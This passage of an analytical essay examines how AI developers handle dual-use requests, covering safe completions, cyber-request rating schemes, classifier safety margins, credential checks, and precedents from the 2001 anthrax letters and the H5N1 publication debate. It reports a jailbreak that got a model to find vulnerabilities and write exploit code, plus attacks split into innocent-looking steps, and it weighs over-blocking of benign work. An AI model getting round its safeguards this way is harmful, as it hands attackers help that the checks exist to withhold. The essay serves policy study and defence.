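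OpenAI tested safe completion on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. On dual-use prompts, the share of responses that complied with the policy was 9 percentage points higher for GPT-5 than for o3. Because the two models differ in much besides their safety training, OpenAI also trained a pair of models that differed only in that training. Human reviewers, who did not see the policy, judged 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Unsafe responses also tended to be less harmful with safe completion. Among unsafe responses to 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

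These averages can hide what a specialist loses. The automatic graders scored helpfulness only for safe responses, on a scale from 1 to 4, and gave a 3 for concrete alternatives that advance the user's goal. A model could therefore score well while withholding figures that a licensed pyrotechnician needs. The largest gain in helpfulness for the matched pair, more than one point, was on malicious prompts, where a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with some safety education scores 2.

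Limiting detail also works better against some attackers than others. After reading an overview, the malicious novice still has most of the work to do, but the expert who lacks one idea may find it there. The buffer-overflow explanation names no program and contains no attack code, so a policy against operational detail would probably allow it, even though it makes the expert far more dangerous.

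Evaluators can apply a similar rule when they score models. In *WildSEEK*, a response fails the dual-use criterion if it includes details such as working exploit code (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) or step-by-step instructions for illegal acts. The researchers assume the model knows nothing about the user beyond the cues in the query, so exploit code counts as a failure even if the asker is a security tester who needs it to show a client that a flaw is real. The three models in the study failed on an average of 4.59% of queries, and giving them web search made little difference. This rate measures how often responses included operational detail, and it can't show how many of those answers would have reached someone dangerous. The researchers acknowledge that their criteria reflect particular values and others might give more weight to users' autonomy.

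### Judging cyber requests by their technical content

Irregular, an AI security company, also wants developers to disregard stated intent. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* presents two prompts that ask for identical actions, which include extracting login credentials from a cloud system and deleting its audit logs. Three leading models refused one prompt and complied with the other, although only the stated intent differed. An attacker can easily choose the wording that works. Irregular proposes rating the technical content instead, as low, moderate or high on five parameters:

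- Offensive action contribution: how much of an attack the model would carry out by complying.
- Offensive risk: how much harm could follow, assuming that the asker is an attacker.
- Technical complexity: how much expertise the response demonstrates, whatever the user's own skill.
- Defensive benefit: how much the response would improve the user's defences.
- Expected frequency for legitimate users: how often honest people make such requests.

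Experts rated the credentials request as a meaningful contribution to an attack. They considered its risk moderate, its complexity low to moderate, its defensive benefit limited and its expected frequency low. Irregular describes one highly restrictive policy that permits a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. That policy would refuse both versions of the prompt.

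When rules treat every asker alike, legitimate specialists get refusals too. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems before criminals do, need much of what the criminals need. Irregular concedes that a highly restrictive policy would probably block many useful defensive requests. The frequency rating may count against specialists in particular because few people do their work, but Irregular treats the rating as a weak signal and warns against equating rarity with malice.

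Finer distinctions can reduce this drawback. Irregular's earlier post *Navigating Dual-Use* suggests that a developer might refuse to write attack programs for a newly published flaw but allow them for older ones, which most administrators should already have fixed. This limits the damage no matter who asks. But a tester who needs to find out this week whether a client is exposed to the new flaw still gets no help. The post acknowledges that any policy will refuse some honest users and assist some attackers.

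Rating one prompt at a time can also miss a harmful task that attackers have split into steps that each look innocent, as they did in the GTG-1002 campaign. Irregular lists analyzing whole sequences of prompts as future work.

### One policy for everyone who might ask

Irregular's frequency rating depends on both who sends a request and what it contains. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, goes further by basing the decision on everyone likely to send the message. In its example, 1,000 users want to know which common household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most are probably curious or concerned about safety, and the information is easy to find, so Claude can tell them what not to mix and why. Claude should hesitate more over a request for detailed instructions for making such gases, because those instructions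 are more clearly harmful.

Many people send Claude similar messages, so Anthropic describes Claude's decisions as "more like policies than individual choices". Claude should decline some tasks even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. It can perform other tasks even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, because the possible harm is low or the benefit to everyone else is high.

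Anthropic gives no formula, but this reasoning amounts to comparing two totals. Let n(θ) be the number of people of type θ who send the message, V(θ) the value of the answer to each of them, and L the loss from one serious incident. The policy is to answer if

Σ n(θ) × V(θ) > L × Σ n(θ) × [H(y, θ) − H(y0, θ)].

Dividing both sides by the number of askers turns the totals into averages. The right-hand side is then the average marginal harm, weighted by the stakes, L.

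In the earlier population of a million askers, the buffer-overflow explanation adds 0.52 serious incidents. Suppose it is worth 1 unit to each of the 999,988 students and nothing to the attackers. The next table compares giving everyone the explanation with a rule that withholds any answer with a marginal bound above 0.10.

| Loss from one incident, L | Expected loss per million answers | Value to students | Average over askers | Worst-case limit of 0.10 |
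|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 260,000 | 999,988 | answer | withhold |
| 10 million | 5.2 million | 999,988 | withhold | withhold |

The worst-case rule withholds the explanation in both rows because the explanation's marginal bound is 0.50, set by the expert missing one piece. Under the averaging rule, her effect on the result depends on how rare she is and how much damage she could do. When the loss per incident, L, is 500,000, the benefit to students outweighs the expected harm from her. If the harm were a pandemic, L would be so large that the expected harm from one such reader in a million could outweigh the benefit to everyone else, which fits Anthropic's remark about one user in a million.

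This policy guarantees nothing about an individual answer, and the average is sensitive to small errors about who asks. If the million askers included ten experts missing one piece instead of one, with nine fewer students, the explanation would add 5.02 incidents. At a loss of 500,000 each, the expected loss would be about 2.5 million, and the policy would withhold the explanation. A developer is unlikely to notice nine more experts among a million askers. The number of experts may also change with the policy, since attackers have more reason to ask an assistant that answers.

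When the potential harm is severe enough, this policy also denies answers to honest specialists. Anthropic does not want Claude to produce content that would really help people make biological weapons, even if the user is probably a vaccine researcher. For the worst cases, it sets hard constraints that no instruction or context can change, rather than averaging over the people who might be asking. But it also tells Claude never to regard an unhelpful response as automatically safe, and not to act as if it were the last line of defence.

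### Blocking a margin of harmless requests

Anthropic also places classifiers around its models. These smaller AI systems check requests and responses and block those that look dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately sets them to block some requests that are likely to be benign, which it calls a safety margin.

In a hypothetical example, 100 of 10,000 security requests are harmful. With a narrow margin, a classifier blocks 90 of the harmful requests and 50 of the benign ones. With a wide margin, it blocks 99 harmful requests and 900 benign ones. The wide margin blocks nine more harmful requests and 850 more benign ones, or about 94 extra benign requests for each extra harmful one.

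The margin also makes jailbreaks, techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, less dangerous. A user who gets slightly past the boundary gets answers only to requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic distinguishes these minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them.

Besides requests in the margin, the classifiers block ambiguous requests, such as those to find security vulnerabilities, which both attackers and defenders make. The margin exists because classifiers sometimes misjudge content, so a more accurate classifier can have a smaller margin. Greater accuracy doesn't resolve the ambiguous requests, because even a classifier that recognised content perfectly couldn't identify who is asking.

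### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave a few trusted partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic made Fable 5's safety margin much larger than that of any earlier model, and called the safeguards "stricter than would be ideal" in its launch announcement. One set of restrictions, on help with developing frontier language models, was at first invisible to users. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made the wrong trade-off and would make these safeguards visible, and warned that users might see more false alarms as it refined the classifiers.

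On 12 June, the US government cited national security in ordering Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order. The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

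The order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Claude Haiku 4.5.

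If the baseline is other available models, the bypass added almost nothing to what even an expert could do. This evidence comes from the company with the most to gain from it, and it covers only what the Amazon researchers got the model to do. Someone who gets past the safeguards once might later find a more serious way through, and comparing the outputs can't rule that out. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and that the reported behaviour was routine defensive work on the borderline of what it meant to block.

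Anthropic also objected to the standard that the order implied. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models over a single narrow bypass would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Worst-case requirements raise the same difficulty for prompts as they do for readers, because a developer that has to exclude every successful bypass can comply only by not releasing the model.

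The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Some US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes these organisations as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says it also flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 was one of the models that had reproduced the vulnerabilities and the demonstration. Unless its own safeguards stop such a request, the block does little to hinder an attacker who wants that particular result, and it still denies the better model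 to programmers whose harmless requests are flagged.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for jailbreak severity. The first proposed criterion, "capability gain", is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools. A jailbreak scores low if weaker AI models or other widely available tools can do the same, and high if it can significantly accelerate even experts in the field. The criterion therefore measures marginal harm, against a baseline that changes as existing tools do. The Amazon researchers' bypass would score low on it. The scale would also score how many kinds of attack the jailbreak works for, how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack, and how easily people can find out about it. Governments had no agreed standard of this kind in June.

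### Changes since June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. On 7 August it announced a classifier with a narrower margin, trained on rules that describe benign uses in detail. In tests, the number of biology requests that went to a weaker model fell by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable 5 could now answer many more everyday questions, such as how to interpret laboratory results or symptoms.

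Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design continued to go to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A better classifier had helped people whose questions only resembled dangerous ones, but it couldn't help researchers whose legitimate work requires the dangerous knowledge itself. Anthropic promised these researchers access through programmes for trusted users.

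In November, Anthropic paused general release of new advanced models, a stricter measure than any margin. During the pause, members of the public get no answers from the new models, whether they want to pass an exam or break into a server. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the aim is to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them.

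## What evidence of identity or intent can add

Under these rules, biologists and security testers can't get some answers because an attacker could send the same requests. To give them those answers, a developer needs an intent signal, which is any evidence about what a reader means to do. The kinds of intent signal are easy to confuse, so the table separates them for a person who asks an assistant to help test a company's server for security flaws.

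| What the developer may learn | Example of evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: who the asker is | A checked passport | The asker's skills and plans |
| Competence: what the asker can do | A degree or a practical test | What the asker will do with the skills |
| Authorisation: who permits the work | Signed consent from the server's owner | Whether the asker will keep to its terms |
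| Stated purpose: what the asker claims to want | A sentence in the request | Whether the claim is true |
| Actual intent: what the asker means to do | No direct evidence | Whether the asker will have a change of mind |

Some of this evidence can favor more dangerous readers. For example, a competence test for people asking about buffer overflows would exclude students and malicious novices but admit a malicious expert who lacked one piece of information, the reader whom the explanation would make most dangerous.

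A stated purpose is easy to fake, since an expert can claim to have an exam as easily as a student can. A stated criminal purpose is more informative, because people with harmless purposes rarely claim a criminal one, but attackers can leave it out.

Even accurate knowledge of someone's intent can go out of date. A network administrator might ask about buffer overflows to protect her employer's server, then lose her job a year later and use the answer to attack the server. H(y, θ) includes the harm a reader does at any time after reading, so it can be above zero for someone who is honest today. She might also forward the answer to a colleague, and no check on her could reveal the colleague's intent.

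### How far a check shifts the odds

Bayes' rule gives the effect of evidence on the probability that an asker is malicious. In odds form it is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the asker is malicious, divided by the probability of seeing it if the asker is benign. If both kinds of asker are equally likely to claim they have an exam, the ratio is 1 and the claim doesn't change the odds that the asker is malicious.

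Suppose, using invented figures, that one asker in 1,000 is malicious and that a credential check passes 60% of benign askers and 3% of malicious ones. Before the check, the odds that an asker is malicious are 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio for passing is 0.03/0.60, or 1/20, so the odds for someone who passes are 1 to 19,980. Out of a million askers, 30 malicious and 599,400 benign ones would pass.

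| Group | Malicious | Benign | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All askers | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Admitted | 30 | 599,400 | about 1 in 20,000 |
| Turned away | 970 | 399,600 | about 1 in 413 |

The check makes malicious askers twenty times rarer among the people it admits, but it also turns away 40% of benign askers, or 412 benign askers for each malicious one it stops.

A second check of the same quality would reduce the malicious share to about 1 in 400,000 if the two checks' errors were independent, but it would also leave only 36% of benign askers with an answer. The errors may not be independent, since a forged letter from an employer could satisfy both checks.

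A polygraph would shift the odds much less, judging by an example in the National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009). In the example, ten of 10,000 government employees are spies, again one in 1,000. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies also fails 1,598 loyal employees. A test that fails only about 40 loyal employees lets eight of the spies pass. By these figures, spies are about one in 4,200 of those who pass the stricter test and one in 1,250 of those who pass the more lenient one.

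A developer is also unlikely to know the likelihood ratio, because malicious people who pass don't reveal their intent. The National Research Council reports that the US programme for clearing people to work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins had rejected 192 of 31,349 applications. The screening may have been too lenient, or employers may already have weeded out unsuitable candidates. The council could not tell which, because it didn't know how many applicants were dangerous.

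An average pass rate can also be misleading if the malicious askers who could add the most harm pass more often than the rest. Suppose ten of the 1,000 malicious askers are experts missing one piece and the other 990 are novices. The experts have respectable jobs and pass as often as honest people do, so six of them pass, along with 24 novices. The overall pass rate for malicious askers is still 3%. Using the earlier figures for marginal harm, 0.50 for an expert and 0.002 for a novice, the explanation adds 6.98 serious incidents without the check and 3.05 with it. The check removes 97% of the malicious askers but only 56% of the added harm. Since it also reduces the number of answers, the added harm per answer falls by only 27%.

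### The bound for readers who pass

With the check, the smallest bound on marginal harm that covers every admitted reader is still 0.50, because any expert who is missing one piece and passes the check gains as much from the explanation as before.

The check looks better if the developer calculates the bound before anyone is checked. An expert has a 3% chance of passing and getting the explanation, so her probability of doing serious harm rises by 0.03 × 0.50 = 0.015. An assistant that answered at random could match that figure only by answering everybody 3% of the time, whereas the check gives the student an answer 60% of the time. Evidence about the reader can therefore give the student and the expert different chances of an answer to the same request, which no content-only rule can do.

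But the figure of 0.015 holds only if every malicious expert in Θ has at most a 3% chance of passing. A reader's type includes the reader's means, which can include a stolen login. A malicious expert with a stolen login passes every time, so the bound returns to 0.50. One who can keep applying under new names has a better than even chance of passing within 23 attempts.

Excluding every expert who is missing one piece would lower the bound to 0.002, the novice's figure. It is hard to think of a test that would do this with certainty, because experts can pretend to be novices and may have clean criminal records. The developer could reliably exclude experts who lack the fact the explanation teaches by giving it only to people who prove they already know that fact, but this would exclude the student too.

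The developer can instead claim the bound of 0.002 if it assumes that no such expert has passed the check. With a good check, this is more plausible than assuming that the general public includes no such expert.

### Deterrence

Identification can also lower H itself by changing what a reader dares to do. Suppose a successful break-in is worth 1 to the expert missing one piece, being caught is worth −4, and she has a 1% chance of being caught while anonymous. Without the explanation, she expects 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06 from attacking, so she attacks. With it, she would expect 0.60 − 0.04 = 0.56.

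Now suppose the assistant explains buffer overflows only to people who have proved their identity, and keeps a record that would raise her chance of getting caught to 20%. If she asks and then attacks, her expected payoff is 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20. She does better to attack without asking, so offering the explanation on these terms leaves her probability of doing serious harm at 0.10, even though the developer never found out that she was malicious.

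Deterrence can therefore work even if the developer is a poor judge of intent, but only if the reader expects the record to lead to her and minds being caught. If being caught would reduce her payoff by only 1, her expected payoff from asking and attacking is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40, so she asks. An attacker in a country whose police won't pursue her, or one using somebody else's account, has even less to fear. A single undeterred expert in Θ keeps the bound at 0.50, though deterring the others could still reduce average harm considerably.

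### Credentials for risky categories of answer

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (May 2025), Evžen Wybitul of ETH Zurich proposes combining evidence about the person asking with a judgement of the content. The developer would define categories of risky output, train classifiers to recognise them, and publish the credentials required for each. AI companies ran similar programmes in 2026.

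Wybitul suggests starting with two categories of request. Everyday questions and general programming would require no credential. Advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis, and cybersecurity beyond the most basic textbooks would require proof that the asker belongs to an institution. A third party would check the asker's organisational email address and get an authorised representative to confirm the affiliation. The assistant would still refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone.

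In Wybitul's example, a user asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. An immunologist might need to know this, but an attacker could ask it as one of a series of innocent-looking questions about making a virus harder for the immune system to detect. The model begins to answer, and a classifier checks whether the output is advanced virology. What happens next depends on the classifier and the user:

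- If the classifier is confident and the user lacks the credential, the system stops the answer and explains which credential is necessary.
- If the classifier is unsure, the answer continues, and the system logs it for later review.
- If the user has the credential, the answer continues, with a log in the background for audits.

A separate classifier that is fast enough to use may be less capable than the model it monitors, and the model's output may evade it. Wybitul therefore suggests building the classifier into the model with a method called gradient routing. During training, only virology examples would update a small separate module, so that the specialist knowledge collects there. The model would learn to switch the module on whenever it needed that knowledge, and switching it on would trigger the credential check. Gradient routing has shown promise in smaller models, but Wybitul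 acknowledges that this design still needs testing in large ones.

The paper argues that such a system improves both safety and usefulness, "solving the dual-use dilemma". The system does help the verified virologist, who can get an answer that a stranger can't. It would do less about the buffer-overflow explanation. Introductory courses teach that material, so the explanation would probably require no credential, and the expert missing one piece could still read it.

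For answers that do require a credential, the claim depends on how well an affiliation indicates intent. An attacker who takes over a researcher's email account gets the researcher's access. The logs then point to the researcher, so the credential requirement neither keeps the attacker out nor deters them.

Sharing is a problem even if every credential is genuine. In the invented example, the check admitted 599,400 benign askers. If one in 100,000 of them passes the answer to a malicious expert, knowingly or not, about six malicious experts get it secondhand, as many as passed the check themselves. Even a check that stopped every malicious asker would not keep the answer from these six.

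Wybitul concedes that the system would reduce privacy, make access unequal and produce false alarms, and hopes that better verification and classifiers can lessen these problems. Many of the people with less access would presumably be those who work outside any institution.

### The anthrax letters of 2001

Insiders are harder to stop than thieves because their credentials are genuine. The best-known case involved a material, not a text, but it raises the same difficulty of screening people. In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to two US senators and several media organisations. At least 22 people developed anthrax, and five died. The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, sent the letters and acted alone. Ivins killed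 himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so the case never went to trial.

Genetic tests led the FBI to a flask of spores that Ivins created and maintained. Very few people had ever had access to it, and the investigators say they ruled out everyone except Ivins. Restricting access did not prevent the attack, but it gave them a short list of suspects.

Investigators had earlier suspected Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the laboratory. He seemed to know how to spread anthrax by post, and had filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic that treats it. Both had innocent explanations. People in biodefence often devise attack scenarios for training exercises, and Hatfill had a persistent infection. The FBI eventually cleared him because he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask.

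At the FBI's request, a committee of the National Academies reviewed the science used in the anthrax investigation. The National Academies' announcement, *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), reports that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) calls the link between the mailed anthrax and the flask "not as conclusive as stated" by the Justice Department. The genetic results were consistent with the link, but some of the same mutations might have arisen independently in other anthrax. The committee also found no firm basis for estimating how much skill the sender needed. It did not examine the rest of the criminal investigation or take a position on anyone's guilt.

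If the FBI is right that Ivins sent the anthrax letters, the government had checked the sender before the attacks and checked him again afterward. According to the Associated Press' *Panel* (2011), the federal personnel office ran background checks on laboratory employees when Ivins joined in 1980. A laboratory spokesman said that scientists who handled anthrax had to undergo medical screening (Shapiro, *Anthrax Case Puts Focus On Security Clearances*, 2008). The military gave Ivins a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the letters.

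A court-ordered panel, made up mostly of psychiatrists, found that Ivins had a long psychiatric history that should have kept him away from anthrax. He left it off his annual medical forms but named one of his psychiatrists on disclosure forms. The Associated Press reports that background investigators never interviewed her. A more thorough check might have excluded him. The panel studied only one man, whom the FBI had already identified, so its findings don't show how many harmless scientists the same standard would have excluded.

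The laboratory's controls may also have been weaker than they looked. PBS's *Secret Reports With Security Spotty Many Had Access to Anthrax* describes two unpublished security reviews that found new recruits worked with deadly germs before their background checks were done. More people may have been able to reach the anthrax than the investigators assumed. If one of them sent the letters, the case involves a missing background check rather than one that wrongly cleared someone.

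The general problem doesn't depend on whether Ivins was guilty. The National Research Council points out that people accused or convicted in several major US terrorism and espionage cases had already passed screening. NTI's *Risky Business* cites an estimate that insiders carried out about 43% of data breaches. Screening can even do harm if it makes an organisation complacent. The National Research Council relays a warning from industrial psychologists that theft might increase if employers introduce an honesty test for applicants and then stop using video surveillance. A developer who stopped monitoring verified users would run a similar risk.

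### The reader's intent in criminal law

Legislators have faced the same problem with instructions for making bombs. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, a recipe for a similar bomb appeared on the internet within hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). In 1999 Congress passed 18 U.S.C. § 842(p), which covers information about making or using explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones. It creates two offences:

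- Subsection (2)(A) forbids teaching or distributing the information with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence.
- Subsection (2)(B) forbids teaching it or giving it to a person while knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime.

Subsection (2)(A) depends on the speaker's intent, and (2)(B) depends on what the speaker knows about the reader's intent. In 1995 the Senate approved an earlier version that applied to anyone who intended or knew that the information would be used in a crime, and it mentioned no particular recipient. Read literally, that version might have covered the publisher of a chemistry book who knew that some unidentified reader would misuse it.

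In December 2025 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered for the first time whether (2)(B) violates the right to free speech, and upheld it. Daley (2025), in *4th Circ. Upholds 25-Year Sentence For Bomb Instruction*, reports that Christopher Arthur had taught an FBI informant how to use explosives to repel federal agents. One judge dissented, fearing that the decision could discourage lawful speech. According to WCCB Charlotte's *Man Sentenced To 25 Years For Teaching Bomb-Making To Person Targeting Authorities*, the informant told Arthur that federal agents had confiscated some of his weapons and that he wanted help preparing for their return. This stated purpose was presumably as false as an attacker's claim to be a student, but Arthur taught him after hearing it. At his trial, Arthur said that his training was for self-defence, not attacks on the government.

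The law professor Eugene Volokh considers (2)(B) constitutional and (2)(A) unconstitutional, though he grants in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attorney General Nominee Eric Holder, the First Amendment, and Crime-Facilitating Speech* that there are plausible arguments for (2)(A). His reasons come from his *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), which compares information that helps criminals with guns, alcohol and video recorders. All of them have good and bad uses, and the distributor usually can't tell which a given customer has in mind. It is illegal to sell alcohol to someone the seller knows is a minor, but a manufacturer may supply distributors in a college town even though some of the alcohol is almost certain to reach minors.

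A publisher who knows that a few of many thousands of readers will misuse a book differs from someone advising a known criminal. Volokh imagines a retired burglar whose friend asks how to open a particular safe. The burglar hopes his friend will give up the plan but tells him anyway. His advice helps the crime as much as if he had wanted it to happen, and it has almost no lawful use, so Volokh thinks the law should be able to punish such advice.

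Volokh would let the law restrict speech that substantially helps criminals in three situations:

- The speaker addresses a few people and knows they are likely to use the information for a crime.
- The information has virtually no lawful uses, as with other people's passwords.
- The harm would be extraordinarily serious, as with nuclear or biological attacks.

He is confident about the rule for known criminals and more tentative about the other rules, which apply regardless of who the readers are. He accepts that restrictions meant to prevent extraordinary harms would almost certainly suppress some valuable speech.

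Volokh's discussion of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, shows why he hesitates to judge a published work by its worst readers. The book sold about 13,000 copies, and a trial court counted one reader in ten years who had used it. Others may have gone undiscovered, but Volokh suspects that most readers were curious or enjoyed the fantasy. An appeals court nevertheless held that the publisher could be liable for a murder. The publisher had conceded, for that stage of the case, that it intended to help criminals, so the court did not have to infer its intent. The lawsuit took the book off the market, and opponents of censorship then posted free copies online.

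Like the retired burglar's advice, an assistant's answer goes to one person, but the developer usually knows no more about that person than a publisher knows about a buyer. By Volokh's reasoning, the case for punishing a dual-use answer would be weak unless the user had revealed a criminal plan or the subject was as dangerous as a biological weapon.

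## Selective disclosure in the debates over dual-use biology

Biologists have argued for more than two decades about how to publish results that an attacker could use. A journal has even less control over its readers than an AI company has over its users, because anyone can anonymously read a published paper and pass it on. Editors can ask authors to leave out a dangerous detail, but then other scientists lose it too. Selective disclosure is meant to avoid this loss by publishing the conclusions and giving the details only to people who need them.

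### Mousepox and the Fink report

In 2001 Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Australia published a paper on mousepox, a mouse disease caused by a relative of the smallpox virus. They had been trying to develop an infectious contraceptive to control mice, a serious farm pest there. Unexpectedly, their altered virus killed mice that should have been resistant, including some vaccinated ones. Critics feared that the paper would suggest to an attacker how to make a human poxvirus overcome vaccination. Defenders replied that related findings were already in print and that people who develop vaccines and treatments needed the warning. The first reply is an argument from availability, which has the usual weakness that an attacker might never have found the earlier papers.

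In 2004 a committee of the US National Academies, led by the geneticist Gerald Fink, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report. According to NTI, a nonprofit that funded the study, the committee named seven categories of "experiments of concern" that deserve careful review before they begin, including experiments that would show how to make a vaccine ineffective. One advantage of reviewing a plan rather than a manuscript is that there are no results yet to leak. But reviewers have to predict the results, and the mousepox team had not expected theirs.

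The committee left publication decisions to scientists and journals. Supporters thought that only specialists could judge what a result made possible, and that government control would drive people out of useful research. Sceptics pointed out that scientists and editors have an interest in publishing and little training in security. The committee also recommended a national advisory board, and the US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) the same year.

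### Two papers on bird flu

The board received its best-known case in autumn 2011. Two research teams had altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a model for humans. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted one paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison the other to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams. Until then, nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals this way.

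Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* describes five and a half weeks of deliberation by the NSABB, with hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls. On 21 November the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions but restrict the methods and data, which in Bostrom's terms meant publishing the idea and withholding the data. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) later explained that the aim was to tell the world that H5N1 could cause a pandemic while omitting details that would let someone misuse the research directly.

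Besides terrorism, the board was concerned about an accidental release, which CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) gives as a further reason for the original advice. Checking readers' intentions would not have removed the risk of an accident.

### What restricted access would have required

The advice depended on a system for sharing the details, which didn't exist. Someone would have had to hold the missing sections, decide who needed them, and check applicants from many countries, including some where H5N1 was circulating in poultry. Recipients would have had to keep the details to themselves while using them, but a laboratory can't easily look for a particular mutation without telling its technicians what to look for.

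A group that receives restricted details is hard to keep both useful and secure. One leak to the public would end the restriction for everyone. If each recipient independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking the details (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with 100 recipients and about 63% with 1,000.

US law and policy were another obstacle to selective disclosure. Since 1985, US policy had been to classify fundamental research if national security required control and otherwise to leave it unrestricted. It made no provision for an unclassified paper that only some people could read. Export rules generally exempt research intended for open publication, but scientists who sent withheld details abroad might have needed a licence. A freedom-of-information request might also have forced the government to release an unclassified copy.

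Restricting access could also offend the countries whose help mattered most. The National Academies' *Official Statements* lists a World Health Organization (WHO) warning from 30 December 2011 that the research could undermine the pandemic preparedness agreement reached that year. Under the agreement, countries share flu virus samples and in return gain better access to benefits such as vaccines. A government that shared samples but was refused the results might stop sharing.

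In January 2012, flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in experiments of this kind. Healio's *NSABB defends decision to not publicize details of engineered virulent H5N1 strain* (2012) reports that members of the board defended their advice in *Science* and *Nature*. The WHO held a consultation in February, at which the authors presented unpublished data and clarified their results. Participants concluded that publishing both papers in full after a delay would be better than publishing redacted versions sooner, partly because nobody could set up restricted access quickly.

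### The board reverses its advice

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts, new data on the virus in the field and a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

The majority concluded that neither manuscript would enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread between ferrets through the air. The minority concluded from Fouchier's data that the altered viruses did spread this way and seemed as pathogenic as the original strain, so they thought his paper would be immediately useful to an attacker. They were less concerned about Kawaoka's work, which used less virulent strains.

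The two groups also disagreed about the benefits. The majority thought that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance and help officials choose vaccine strains. The minority replied that H5N1 might evolve differently in nature, that focusing on the laboratory mutations might distract from more important ones, and that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

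In both votes, the NSABB applied a rule that considered only a paper's content. The board supports unrestricted communication unless the information could be directly misused to create a significant near-term risk, or the risks of misuse are so great that no benefit could justify them. A member who considered a paper too dangerous for the public had no practical way to vote for sharing it only with flu laboratories. All the members wanted this option, and the board urged the government to develop it quickly because it expected findings in the very near future that only selected people should see.

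MDedge reported that the new advice brought the board into line with the WHO. In April, Collins (2012) announced in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that he and the US health secretary agreed with the advice. The Dutch government conducted its own review and granted Fouchier an export licence. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The case is poor evidence about how well selective disclosure would have worked, because the board changed its assessment of the papers before anyone had tried it.

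### Openness and restriction

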